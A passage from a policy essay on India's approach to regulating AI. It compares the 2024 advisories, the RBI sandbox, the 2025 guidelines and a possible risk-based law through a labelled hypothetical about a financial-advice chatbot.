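Sector regulators have less power over companies further up the supply chain. A bank's regulator can punish the bank, but the company that trained the model may not hold a licence that the regulator could revoke. Tripathy expected the 2024 duties to reach such developers through contracts, with intermediaries demanding warranties, audits and compensation for losses. A big bank could insist on those terms, but a small lender would probably have to accept whatever its supplier offered. Deepfakes and cyberattacks also affect every sector, and regulators who write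 their own AI rules may disagree, as the RBI, SEBI and the insurance regulator did over the terms of their sandboxes. The AI Governance Group could help coordinate them if it has enough authority to settle such disagreements.

ORF's fullest argument for risk-based regulation is the June 2024 report *Moving Horizons* by Samir Saran, Anulekha Nandi and Sameer Patil. They call for continual reassessment, which answers the objection that any fixed list of dangerous uses will soon be out of date. Sorting by risk would also have avoided the main defect of the first advisory, which required permission based on whether a model was "unreliable" rather than on the harm its use could cause. Every large language model sometimes gets things wrong, so a film recommender needed permission as much as a tool that suggests drug doses.

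The difficulty is that a framework regulators keep revising needs more skilled staff than one they write once, and in 2024 India lacked even basic standards for testing AI. It cannot simply borrow them, because, as Tripathy points out, many Indian languages assign a gender to nouns, so a bias test designed for English may miss problems in Hindi or Marathi. The flexibility would also burden companies, since a product that was low-risk at launch could move into a stricter class a year later. Saran, Nandi and Patil have the better answer to rapid change, but it depends on regulators whom India would first have to hire and train. A law could start with a few uses where the harm is clear, such as credit decisions, and add others as that capacity grows.

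### An invented example: a chatbot that gives financial advice

Suppose a start-up in Pune has 20,000 users and a chatbot built on another company's language model. The chatbot asks people about their income and debts, then suggests how much to keep in the bank, put into mutual funds or spend on insurance. The last row of the table is a guess at what a risk-based law might contain.

| Regime | Who must approve what | When |
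|---|---|---|
| RBI sandbox | The RBI approves entry to a live test | Before the test; entry is optional |
| Advisory of 1 March 2024 | The central government approves an "under-testing" or unreliable model | Before launch, with no deadline for a decision |
| Advisory of 15 March 2024 | No approval; the company labels the model and notifies users | At launch |
| Guidelines of November 2025 | No approval specific to AI | Not applicable |
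| Risk-based law | Possibly a regulator or independent assessor, if the use counts as high-risk | Probably before launch |

The sandbox has the clearest procedure, and the RBI's lists of what it will test include both financial advice and AI. A business admitted to the sandbox would still ordinarily have to register with SEBI if it charges for advice on securities, and the RBI cannot waive that requirement. If it recommends insurance policies, it may also come under the insurance regulator. These duties apply whatever AI policy MeitY adopts.

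Under the first advisory, the founders would have struggled to tell whether they needed permission. Their chatbot generates its own answers, so it may not be an intermediary, though Tripathy treats ChatGPT as one. It might still have been a "platform", which has no legal definition. If the advisory did apply, their model would surely count as unreliable, because it occasionally invents an interest rate. A cautious lawyer would have told them on 2 March to wait. By 5 March the lawyer could have cited Chandrasekhar's exemption for start-ups, but with a warning that it was only a post on X.

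After 15 March 2024, the chatbot's developers could launch it without asking the government for permission. A label and consent notice would be an inexpensive precaution, even if nobody was sure that the advisory applied to the developers. A large service that distributed the chatbot could set stricter terms. WhatsApp, which received the advisory, might insist on audits or compensation for losses if it offered the chatbot to its users.

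Under the 2025 guidelines, the start-up must follow SEBI's rules and data protection law, and any further safeguards are voluntary. The February 2026 rules on synthetic content don't seem to cover a chatbot that only produces text, because their definition covers audio and visual material. They could apply if the company added a lifelike video of a famous investor reading out the advice.

A risk-based law would classify the chatbot by what it does. Explaining how a mutual fund works is fairly harmless, but telling a retired customer to move her savings into one could cost her a lot of money. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not investment advice, so an Indian law that copied it might put this product in a lower risk class. Under the approach that Saran, Nandi and Patil favour, a regulator could raise the classification after a run of complaints. The start-up would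 then have to test and document a product that thousands of people already relied on, and the law would need to specify whether the chatbot could keep operating in the meantime.
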